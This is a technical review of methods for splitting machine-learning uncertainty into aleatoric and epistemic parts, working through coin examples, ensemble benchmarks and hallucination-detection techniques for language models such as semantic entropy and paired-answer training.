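The ICLR blog post wrongly reports that Wimmer and colleagues' axioms make the learner's epistemic uncertainty about the coin close to zero because only two models remain. It presents this as a direct contradiction between two schools, since it reports that mutual information makes the same uncertainty maximal. If we draw a chance of heads α from the uniform belief and replace it with 1 with probability α and with 0 otherwise, the replacement equals α on average. This procedure therefore spreads the belief out around the same mean, and it turns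 the uniform belief into the belief that the coin has two heads or two tails.

The second axiom therefore requires the learner with two candidates to be at least as uncertain as the learner with the uniform belief. The uniform belief already has the maximum uncertainty, so the two learners must be equally uncertain. The stricter version would require the learner with two candidates to exceed that maximum, so no measure could satisfy both axioms. The axioms do not support the claim that this learner knows a lot, which rests on intuition.

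The intuition still has some merit, because a single toss distinguishes a two-headed coin from a two-tailed one, while no finite number of tosses determines the odds of an arbitrary coin exactly. But before that toss, a learner choosing between the two candidates can't predict the result at all, although someone who knew which coin it was could predict it perfectly.

The expected excess log loss over a series of tosses shows how both can be true. For the learner with two candidates, it is 1 bit on the first toss and zero afterwards, because the first toss reveals which coin it is. For the learner with the uniform belief, it is 0.28 bits on the first toss, 0.20 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The total reaches 1.03 bits after seven tosses and grows without limit. Mutual information measures the expected excess loss on the next outcome from not knowing the coin's bias, not how much there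 is to learn about the model. If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about the outcome that comes from not knowing its distribution, 1 bit is the right answer for the coin with two heads or two tails.

### What more data would do to the uncertainty

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a decision instead of a list of axioms. A person has to choose an action a before learning the outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures the result. The person's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action has under their beliefs p:

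h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

As before, this is the variance under squared loss and the entropy under log loss, so the two splits are the same idea applied to two kinds of decision.

Reducible uncertainty is the expected fall in h as new data arrive:

reducible uncertainty = h[p now] − E[h[p after the new data]]

The expectation is over data that the real process would produce. The uncertainty that remains after unlimited data is irreducible only for a given loss, learning method and way of collecting data. The full 1 bit is irreducible for the coin in Young's argument, because nobody is allowed to toss it. The class gap is also irreducible for a learner that fits only straight lines and estimates the noise from their errors.

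A learner doesn't know the process that generates its data, so it has to predict new data with its own model. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, for a Bayesian learner whose posterior would settle on a single model, both terms of the entropy split are estimates based on such predictions. Average entropy estimates how much predictive entropy would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information estimates how much it would fall. Each estimate has the lowest expected squared error under the learner's own beliefs, but it can still be inaccurate.

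If coin A is fair, the true fall in uncertainty is zero, but the estimate is 0.158 bits. The error can be larger. If a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, the forecast for heads is 4/5, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, which splits into 0.60 aleatoric and 0.12 epistemic. The expected fall from more data is therefore 0.12 bits, but the uncertainty will rise by 0.28 bits as further tosses bring the forecast back to 1/2. The epistemic part is a mutual information, which is never negative, so it cannot predict such a rise.

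Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated flips of a fair coin and, separately, normally distributed measurements, with 50 repeats each for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. They used exact Bayesian learners whose model class contained the truth, so the errors came only from a shortage of data. Mutual information gave a rough estimate of the eventual fall in uncertainty when observations were few, and a better one as they increased. They also cite two earlier studies with little training data, whose results suggest that treating all of the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate.

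They recommend replacing the aleatoric–epistemic distinction with quantities defined by a decision. They concede that nobody can obtain unlimited data, so they would rather practitioners estimate the effect of a stated, finite amount of data. This is a clearer question than how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, but the answer still depends on how well the model predicts the new data.

### Systematic error that looks like noise

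Both terms of the split come entirely from the models, and neither compares them with the truth. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, a paper from July, add a term that does. Ordinary risk draws outcomes from the true distribution and scores the model's forecast. Subjective risk swaps the two, drawing outcomes from the model and scoring the true distribution as if it were the forecast. It is high when the model expects outcomes that are in fact improbable. Under log loss, its average over the candidate models is

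expected subjective risk = KL(p̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average entropy of the models

where p is the true distribution. The last two terms are the entropy split, and the first is a bias. If coin A is fair, the sum is 0 + 0.158 + 0.842 = 1 bit. If it favours heads three to one, the sum is 0.208 + 0.158 + 0.842 = 1.208 bits. Only the bias differs, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the coin.

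Alamri and colleagues argue that measures of uncertainty need no axioms, because they follow from the choice of models and loss. Squared loss, for example, gives the variance split plus a squared bias. This explains why published measures disagree, but it doesn't show whether any of them is accurate. The aleatoric term is still the average noise in the candidate models. People want to know the noise in the real process, which appears in the corresponding split of ordinary risk, but they cannot compute it.

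Jiménez and colleagues show that bias can end up in the aleatoric estimate. A network that predicts a mean and a noise variance learns the variance from its own errors. If it predicts c where the true mean is μ and the true noise variance is σ², its expected log loss is lowest when it reports a variance of

v = σ² + (c − μ)²

The systematic error (c − μ)² is therefore counted as noise. For the straight line fitted to the curve x², this error was about 0.11 at x = 0, while the variance between lines fitted to different samples was 0.001. A second model that learns the noise level from the line's errors will estimate it as 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.12. An ensemble of such lines would give an aleatoric estimate of 0.12, twelve times the true noise of 0.01, and an epistemic estimate of 0.001.

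Jiménez and colleagues found the same error in an ensemble of neural networks, which are flexible enough to represent the true function. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly when x is small and flattens out as x grows. The noise variance was x⁴, or 0.0016 at x = 0.2 and 0.41 at x = 0.8. Regularisation prevented the networks from following the oscillations where x was small. The aleatoric estimate there was much too high, while the epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks all made similar errors.

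A user who trusted these estimates would conclude that more data could not help in the region where the networks had the most to learn. The experiment used one artificial curve, so it doesn't show how often this problem occurs. But the formula for v applies to any learner that infers the noise from its own errors.

### Two estimates that rank pictures alike

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the largest set of tests. They applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. For each method, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with five random seeds and ranked the test images by each of the two estimates. The rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. The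 correlation did not fall much when they changed the data to create more epistemic uncertainty.

Some correlation between the two numbers is legitimate. Ambiguous pictures are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks have seen fewer of them and should be less sure how to treat them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, based on comparing disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates from a related split. Since those estimates are in doubt, 0.45 is only a rough guide.

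Easy pictures also raise the correlation. If all the members of an ensemble are nearly certain of the same class, both estimates are close to zero, as they should be. In the table for the fair coin, one estimate rises as the other falls, because the total stays at 1 bit. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of cases. A high value does not prove that either estimate is wrong, but it does mean that the second number adds little to the ranking given by the first.

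A better test compares each estimate with its own target. If the split worked, the epistemic estimates should have been clearly better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and the aleatoric ones clearly better at predicting disagreement among human labellers. The ICLR blog post, describing the same research, reports that the two kinds of estimate did about equally well on each task.

The pictures used as unfamiliar inputs were distorted versions of ordinary ones, which complicates the result. Blurring a picture removes information about the object, so it can increase aleatoric uncertainty as well as make the picture unlike the training data. An aleatoric estimate that rises on such pictures may therefore be correct. The results for human disagreement do not have this problem.

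Mucsányi and colleagues did find one pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. The epistemic estimate came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training pictures. The aleatoric estimate came from an ordinary single network. The Mahalanobis estimate was the best at detecting distorted pictures and was almost unrelated to human disagreement. But the developers' procedure trains the method on distorted pictures, and in this study those had the same kinds and strength of distortion as the test pictures. The method's advantage disappeared when the test distortions were one step stronger. A low correlation is also easy to achieve, since two independent random numbers are uncorrelated.

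### Why the epistemic estimate shrinks in large networks

Other studies find that epistemic estimates collapse as networks grow. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) reported that the estimates become small in larger networks even with little training data. Kirsch (2025) suggested that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones, which would make separately trained copies disagree less.

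Coin A shows the effect of such averaging. If each ensemble member is one value drawn from the posterior, the variance between members is 0.05. If each member is instead the average of ten such values, the variance falls to 0.005. The overall prediction is still 0.5, so the total variance stays at 0.25 and the aleatoric part rises from 0.20 to 0.245. Averaging has moved nine tenths of the epistemic estimate into the aleatoric one, even though the learner has still seen only two tosses.

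In September 2026, Christensen and colleagues added a cause in the formula itself. Some combinations of the two estimates are impossible when there are only a few members. With five members and two classes, for example, an aleatoric estimate of 0 means that every member is certain. At most two can disagree with the majority, so the epistemic estimate must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any other value requires at least one unsure member, and therefore a positive aleatoric estimate.

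The restriction is severe for confident predictions. If the five members give the less likely class an average probability of 0.2%, the total uncertainty is 0.021 bits. The epistemic estimate is highest when four members give that class 0% and the fifth gives it 1%, but that is only 0.005 bits, or 22% of the total. With ten members, the maximum is 32%. A full posterior could reach 100%, since one candidate in 500 could give that class 100% while all the others gave it 0%.

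Christensen and colleagues proved that this arrangement is the extreme case for two classes, and they conjectured that a similar rule holds for more. The restriction applies only when the aleatoric estimate is at most 1/N bits for N members (0.2 bits for five), but confident networks make many predictions in that range.

They then trained networks of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. They left three of the ten classes out of training and used them to test detection of unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Adding members to an ensemble raised that share. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting the unfamiliar classes.

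Part of this fall may be justified, because the larger networks were also more accurate and may have had less left to learn. Christensen and colleagues accept that the formula is not the only cause of the collapse. But the limit alone is a reason not to compare epistemic shares between ensembles with different numbers of members.

### A model with a separate output for each kind

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, April 2026) reports more success with a different design. The system classifies a text by first predicting a few concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five small modules predict each concept, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output trained on human annotators' answers.

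The main test used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. Annotators judged what each review conveyed about the food, service, ambience and noise level, and 52% of their answers were "unknown". The rank correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the share of "unknown" answers was 0.785, compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. The correlation between the epistemic estimate and the system's errors was 0.287, compared with 0.189 for a similar ensemble without the separate output.

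The comparison on aleatoric uncertainty is uneven because Mukherjee and colleagues trained the new output on the same kind of annotators' answers that they used to score it. When they removed this output, the correlation fell to 0.356, level with the best rival. When they kept it but trained it on prediction errors instead, the correlation was 0.523. On GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with 28 emotions, the correlation was only 0.198 even when they trained the output on annotators' answers. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict ambiguity from examples of it, at least in restaurant reviews. This is useful, but it is ordinary supervised learning and does not show that the split works.

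The share of "unknown" answers is also an unclear measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because that uncertainty depends on which outcome is being predicted. If a review never mentions how loud the restaurant is, every annotator may answer "unknown". The text then leaves the actual noise level very uncertain, but there is no uncertainty about what an annotator will answer.

Errors aren't a good test of the epistemic estimate either, because noise also causes errors. A forecast for coin B is wrong half the time, although its epistemic uncertainty is almost zero. A direct test would be to add training data and check whether the epistemic estimate falls while the aleatoric estimate stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues list experiments that vary the modules and how the aleatoric output learns, but none that vary the amount of data.

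Their argument also goes too far in claiming that the two estimates must stay distinct because they depend on different parameters. All the modules and the aleatoric output use the same representation of the text, so their outputs can still rise and fall together.

### A test with known noise

A fair test of the split needs outcomes whose noise the tester has set, and it must vary the amount of data independently of that noise. Two coins and two sample sizes make a small version. One coin is fair and the other lands heads nine times in ten, and each record contains heads in exactly those proportions. An exact Bayesian learner with a uniform prior gives these results, in bits:

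| Coin | Tosses | True entropy | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 10 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| Fair | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| Bent | 10 | 0.469 | 0.595 | 0.055 |
| Bent | 1,000 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.0007 |

The learner separates the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. Its epistemic estimate depends on the number of tosses and hardly at all on the coin. Its aleatoric estimate distinguishes the coins at both sample sizes, although after ten tosses it is too low for the fair coin and too high for the bent one. So the entropy split can work when the model class is right, the posterior is exact and there are enough data. None of these conditions is guaranteed for neural networks, so the split may work less well for them.

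Under the variance split, the epistemic estimates after 1,000 tosses would be 0.00025 for the fair coin and 0.00009 for the bent one. The fair coin's estimate is correctly larger because its tosses are noisier, which leaves its chance of heads less certain. A test of the split should therefore compare each estimate with its own target and not require the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to be uncorrelated.

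The experiments with networks only partly meet these conditions. Jiménez and colleagues set the noise themselves, but their curve was hard to learn where the noise was low and easy where it was high. In ImageNet, ambiguous pictures are also rarer than clear ones, and researchers have to infer the noise from a limited number of human labels, some of which may be careless.

A better test could use clear photographs of ten kinds of object. For half of the kinds, the tester would replace one label in five with a wrong one chosen at random, which adds 1.36 bits of noise. The tester would also delete most of the training pictures for some of the noisy kinds and some of the clean ones. A good aleatoric estimate would be higher for the kinds with replaced labels, while a good epistemic estimate would depend mainly on which kinds had lost pictures. Repeating the test with a network too simple for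 the task would show whether its systematic errors are counted as noise.

Success on such data might not carry over to other tasks. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kahl and colleagues of networks that outline objects in images. In that study, methods that separated the two uncertainties on simulated data did not consistently do so on real data.

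## Language models: one network, many sampled answers

The entropy split compares several models, but training a large language model costs so much that developers rarely train many copies of one. They can easily get many answers from a single copy, though. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A second run on the same question may give a different answer, but the weights are the same. All the answers are therefore draws from one predictive distribution, and more draws only give a more precise estimate of that distribution.

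With a single model, all the sampled answers come from the same weights, so the epistemic term of the entropy split is zero and all the variation among the answers counts as aleatoric. In an ensemble, each forecast comes from a different set of weights, so disagreement among the forecasts can show what the training data did not determine.

That label can be badly wrong. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over 365 cities when asked to name a city in France, and evenly over 365 dates when asked for an obscure person's birthday. The entropy is 8.5 bits in both cases. The spread over cities doesn't reflect ignorance, because every city is a correct answer. But only one date is correct, and a model that had learned it would have no uncertainty, so all 8.5 bits in the birthday case are epistemic.

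A language model's ignorance enters its single output distribution in the same way as it did for the network trained on records of many coins. If the model has not learned a person's birthday, it minimizes its expected log loss by spreading probability over the days of the year. Its sampled answers therefore mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Sampled answers also vary in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed semantic entropy, a measure that ignores this variation. The user samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if a second language model classifies each as implying the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

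Suppose that of ten answers to a question about a birth year, four are "1871", three are "In 1871" and three are "She was born in 1871". Counted as three different strings, the answers have an entropy of 1.57 bits. They all mean the same thing, so they form one group and their semantic entropy is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that guesses a birthday gives a different date each time it is asked, so the semantic entropy of its answers is high. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than token probabilities did.

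Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty about the meaning of the answer. It excludes uncertainty about wording but does not separate the rest into noise and ignorance. The 365 French cities stay in 365 groups, so a user who treats high semantic entropy as a warning of error would reject good answers. A model that has learned a wrong date from its training text may repeat it every time, with a semantic entropy of 0. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods share this second problem because they measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

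The result also depends on how the program draws tokens. Many programs let the user sharpen the probabilities before each draw. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, squaring them and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.94 and 0.06. The entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.32 bits, even though the model is unchanged.

### Predicting pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, the first from the question alone and the second from the question and the first answer. A model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from seeing the first answer, just as a student who knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper. If seeing the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model did not already have the right probabilities.

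Suppose half of the questions in a collection always get the answer "yes" and the other half always get "no", but the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. For a single answer, it should give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the same as if every answer were a fair coin toss. The two cases differ in the probabilities for pairs of answers to the same question. Because the two answers always match, the model should give two yeses a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for fair coin tosses.

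Johnson and colleagues turn this difference into an epistemic variance:

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

The second probability is the model's forecast that another person would also answer y. The table adds coin A, with a uniform prior over its bias, as a case between the two extremes.

| Source of the answers | Yes (or heads) | Two yeses | Second yes after a first | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
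| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Always yes or always no | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |

For coin A, V equals the epistemic term of the variance split, but here it comes from one network's forecasts. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts for pairs are calibrated, V is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the true probability across the questions the model treats alike. This gives a margin of error. If V is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the forecast for at least 95% of those questions.

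The proof does not require the model class to contain the truth. This is an advantage over ensembles, whose members can all make the same systematic error. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each label. An ensemble of eight networks had an average variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. The best network trained on pairs predicted an error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. In a harder version, which scrambled the centre of each picture and added classes, the ensemble's variance was still 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The network trained on pairs predicted an error of 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

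They also trained a small language model, with 19 million weights, to make true statements about the digits of pi. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones. For each statement, the ratio p(y) / p(y again | y) is a confidence score, and in theory the statement is false with probability at most 1 minus this score. The observed share of false statements was usually slightly below that limit. However, some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements scored 10,000 or more.

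The main obstacle to wider use is that training needs two independent answers to each question, while most text gives only one continuation of any passage. The method also measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers people give, so if everyone who answers a question shares a misconception, the model can predict their answers perfectly and show no uncertainty.

### Adding an answer to the prompt

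A variant that needs less compute uses an ordinary language model and puts a possible answer into its prompt. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024. The program samples an answer, adds it to the prompt, asks the question again and measures how much the answer probabilities change. The assumption is that a wrong answer in the prompt will have little influence on a model that has learned the right one.

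For the city question, adding "Lyon" should leave the probability of Lyon roughly unchanged. For the birthday, adding "3 March" might raise the probability of that date from 1 in 365 to more than half. This is the same comparison as in the pairs method, but nobody has trained this model to use the first answer correctly. It may copy the answer because repetition is common in text, or avoid it because the user seems to want a different one. Tomov and colleagues say the method makes strong and unrealistic assumptions about how language models respond to information that conflicts with what they have learned.

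Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, developed a similar test for single tokens. For each of several candidate next tokens, they gave the model the passage, the candidate, a marker showing that a new document begins, and then the passage again. If at least one candidate made the model's next forecast nearly certain, they took the original uncertainty to be mainly epistemic. The test worked better than chance but was less accurate than their main method.

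### Using a larger model as the reference

In their main method, Ahdritz and colleagues compare a small language model with a much larger one. When the small model is uncertain about the next token, they run the large model on the same text. If the large model is nearly certain, they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Otherwise they label it aleatoric. For example, a better model should be confident about the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which is almost fully determined, but should remain uncertain after "Vänern is", because many words could follow.

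They then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts these labels from the small model's internal activations. Once trained, the probe runs without the large model. In the main experiments, the small model had 7 billion weights and the large one 65 billion. On Wikipedia articles written after both models' training data ended, the probe scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without further training, it scored above 0.8 on code.

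The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could score well by a shortcut. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore trained separate probes on tokens where the small model had nearly the same entropy. They also balanced the preceding tokens, since almost any model is uncertain after a full stop. But they made the task easier by leaving out tokens where the large model was only moderately more certain than the small one.

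The accuracy of the labels depends on what the large model has learned. If neither model has learned an obscure person's birthday, both will be uncertain about it, and the method will wrongly label the small model's uncertainty aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their probe identifies what a larger model would have learned. This helps in deciding when to use a larger model, but it is not a general measure of ignorance.

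### Gradient norms

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from one trained model without extra data. They agree that training discards the posterior and keeps only its highest point. Their method estimates how much a prediction would change if the weights were slightly different.

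Let g be the gradient, which lists how fast the predicted probability changes with each weight. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior over the weights, the variance of the prediction is approximately

gᵀ Σ g

Nobody can compute Σ properly for a language model whose training data are not public. Grünefeld and colleagues assume the weights are independent and equally uncertain, which reduces the epistemic estimate, up to an unknown constant, to the sum of the squared entries of g. Their aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For an answer of several tokens, they average the probabilities before taking the gradient. Both estimates together take one forward and one backward pass through the network.

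The assumption can hide large differences in variance, as it does in the model with two nearly identical features. That model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its gradient is (x₁, x₂), and the sum of squares is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). But the true variance is about 200 times larger at (1, −1), because the data determine the sum of the weights much better than their difference. The gradient measures how sensitive a prediction is to the weights, but not which changes in the weights the data rule out.

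Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the assumption of equal uncertainty becomes more accurate in very large networks, and that estimating the covariance Σ from the wrong data can be worse than making that assumption. They tested the second claim on a network that sorts newsgroup messages by topic. Assuming equal uncertainty preserved the ranking of messages with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for a covariance estimated from only one group of topics. In small classification problems where they could sample the posterior, the rank correlation with the true variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

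The results for language models were weaker. Grünefeld and colleagues tested four models on TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones. For the "self-assessment" method, they asked the model whether its own answer was true.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
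|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, from the gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both of the last two | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic estimate was close to guessing on factual questions, where ignorance should matter most. Combining it with the aleatoric estimate gave the best result on TruthfulQA, but most of that score came from the aleatoric part. The method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives. Grünefeld and colleagues say that the results vary too much to rely on for individual answers, and that the unknown constant prevents comparisons between models.

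### A test with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues asked whether such estimates still work when a question has more than one right answer. They defined epistemic uncertainty as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's distribution over groups of answers with the same meaning.

If only one answer is right, this divergence is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the model gives no answer a probability above 25%, the right answer has at most 25%, so the divergence is at least 2 bits. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty if the model is accurate on average.

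These links disappear when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if both are right and equally common, and 1 bit if only one is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation from that distribution alone can tell the cases apart.

To test this, they needed questions with a known p*. They took two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often each right answer occurs in Wikipedia together with keywords from the question. For example, one question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. The counts for heat, fuel and oxygen were 31, 32 and 25, so p* is 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. This gave 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. TriviaQA supplied questions with one right answer.

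They tested three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without training to follow instructions. The score is the probability that an estimate correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the six versions. For the ensemble, they combined the three models and calculated mutual information.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
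|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The results for MAQA are near chance. AmbigQA scores are somewhat better, partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates ranked cases in the wrong order. If three answers are equally common, a model that gives them equal probability has an entropy of 1.58 bits and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives one of them 98% and the others 1% each has an entropy of only 0.16 bits, but it diverges from the true distribution by 2.85 bits.

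Larger models did not solve the problem. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often have learned none of the right answers and produce many different wrong ones, so high entropy still indicates ignorance.

Some of the agreement behind the high TriviaQA scores is also built in, because when a question has one right answer, the entropy and the target both come from the same distribution of sampled answers. When Grünefeld and colleagues used whether an answer was correct as the target, semantic entropy scored only 0.55 on TriviaQA.

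The target is also open to question. According to the Wikipedia counts, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* should say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% is never wrong, but its divergence from p* is 1.29 bits. A model that gives a wrong name 60% of the time, and otherwise names the two princesses in the right proportion, has a divergence of 1.32 bits. A user who wants one correct name would care much more about the second model's error. The test therefore shows that the estimates fail to predict distance from p*, but not that they fail to predict wrong answers.

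For the ensemble, the test compares estimated uncertainty with an actual gap, so a large estimate for one question isn't necessarily a mistake, as with coin A. But over hundreds of questions, larger estimates should tend to go with larger gaps, and on MAQA they did not.

### Later work on ambiguous questions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also finds that ambiguity distorts these estimates, and that it can do so in either direction. When a question has several valid answers, correct responses from Gemma 3 12B get higher uncertainty scores and are harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question leaves out necessary information, the scores are too low, because the model picks one interpretation and answers consistently. The models almost never asked for clarification. Changing the warning threshold cannot correct both errors at once. Some models recognised missing information better when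 they had to state their confidence in words.

One remedy is to estimate the ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores. However, its trained models need examples already labelled as ambiguous or not, and the study covers only English. *From Answers to Interpretations* (September 2026) argues that varied answers can be a misleading sign of ambiguity and proposes estimating it from a question's plausible interpretations, without generating answers. This suits a question that leaves out a country or a year, but it would not help with the request for a French city, which has one interpretation and many right answers.

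### Ensembles of language models

Sampling from several language models restores the comparison between models that is lost with only one. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 paper, uses a small ensemble of different models of similar size. It compares the similarity of answers within each model with the similarity between models, and treats the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. If one model always gives a person's birthday as 3 March and another always gives 9 June, the similarity is 1 within each model and 0 between them. The difference of 1 reveals an error that neither model's semantic entropy would reveal. If two models both spread their answers evenly over 365 French cities, the similarity is 1/365 within and between models, so the difference is correctly 0. But the difference is also 0 if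 both models spread their answers evenly over 365 birthdays. Mutual information would be 0 too, so neither measure detects missing knowledge when both models lack it in the same way.

According to Tomov and colleagues, cost usually limits ensembles of language models to fine-tuning, the adjustment of a trained model for a particular task. They cite Balabanov and Linander's work on ensembles made with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights. A LoRA correction to it made from two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows, has about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. The developer can therefore store one copy of the original model and many corrections.

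An ensemble of fine-tuned copies of one model can show uncertainty that the fine-tuning data did not resolve. If a hospital fine-tunes ten copies on a few hundred of its own records, the copies may disagree about cases that those records hardly cover. But all ten start from the same weights, so they may agree about what the original model never learned. If it never learned a person's birthday and the hospital's records don't mention it, the copies may all give nearly the same even distribution over the days of the year, in which case the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

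## Decisions that depend on which kind of uncertainty it is

Suppose you can bet on the next toss of a coin. You call heads or tails, and you win £1 if you are right and lose £1 if you are wrong. The expected gain is zero for both coin A and coin B, because the averaged prediction gives each side a 0.5 chance.

The same holds for any single bet. If an action a has loss ℓ(a, y) when the outcome is y, its expected loss averaged over the candidate models is

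Σₕ p(h | D) Σ_y p(y | h) ℓ(a, y) = Σ_y p̄(y) ℓ(a, y)

The right-hand side depends on the models only through their averaged prediction p̄. A person who wants the lowest expected loss therefore does not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This holds only if the loss depends on a single outcome, the person cannot find out more before acting, and the action does not affect what they learn for later decisions. It also assumes a single posterior, since a cautious person with a credal set may treat A and B differently even when the other conditions hold.

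### Bets on more than one outcome

Suppose the bet is on whether the next two tosses will match. The chance is 0.5 for coin B but 0.6 for coin A, because a coin that favours one side tends to repeat it. Someone who has only the single-toss forecasts and multiplies them gets 0.5 for both coins. If they bet that A's tosses will differ, they win 40% of the time, when betting on a match would have won 60%.

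Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove a limit on such losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate prediction instead of the exact averaged one loses at most √(2d) in reward on average, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the exact prediction and the approximate one. Both predictions must cover all the outcomes that affect the reward. For two tosses of coin A, d is 0.0201 and the limit is 0.201, barely more than the 0.2 lost in the example. For one toss, d is zero, so nothing is lost.

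Their main example is a service that recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of user, with these chances of enjoying each film:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
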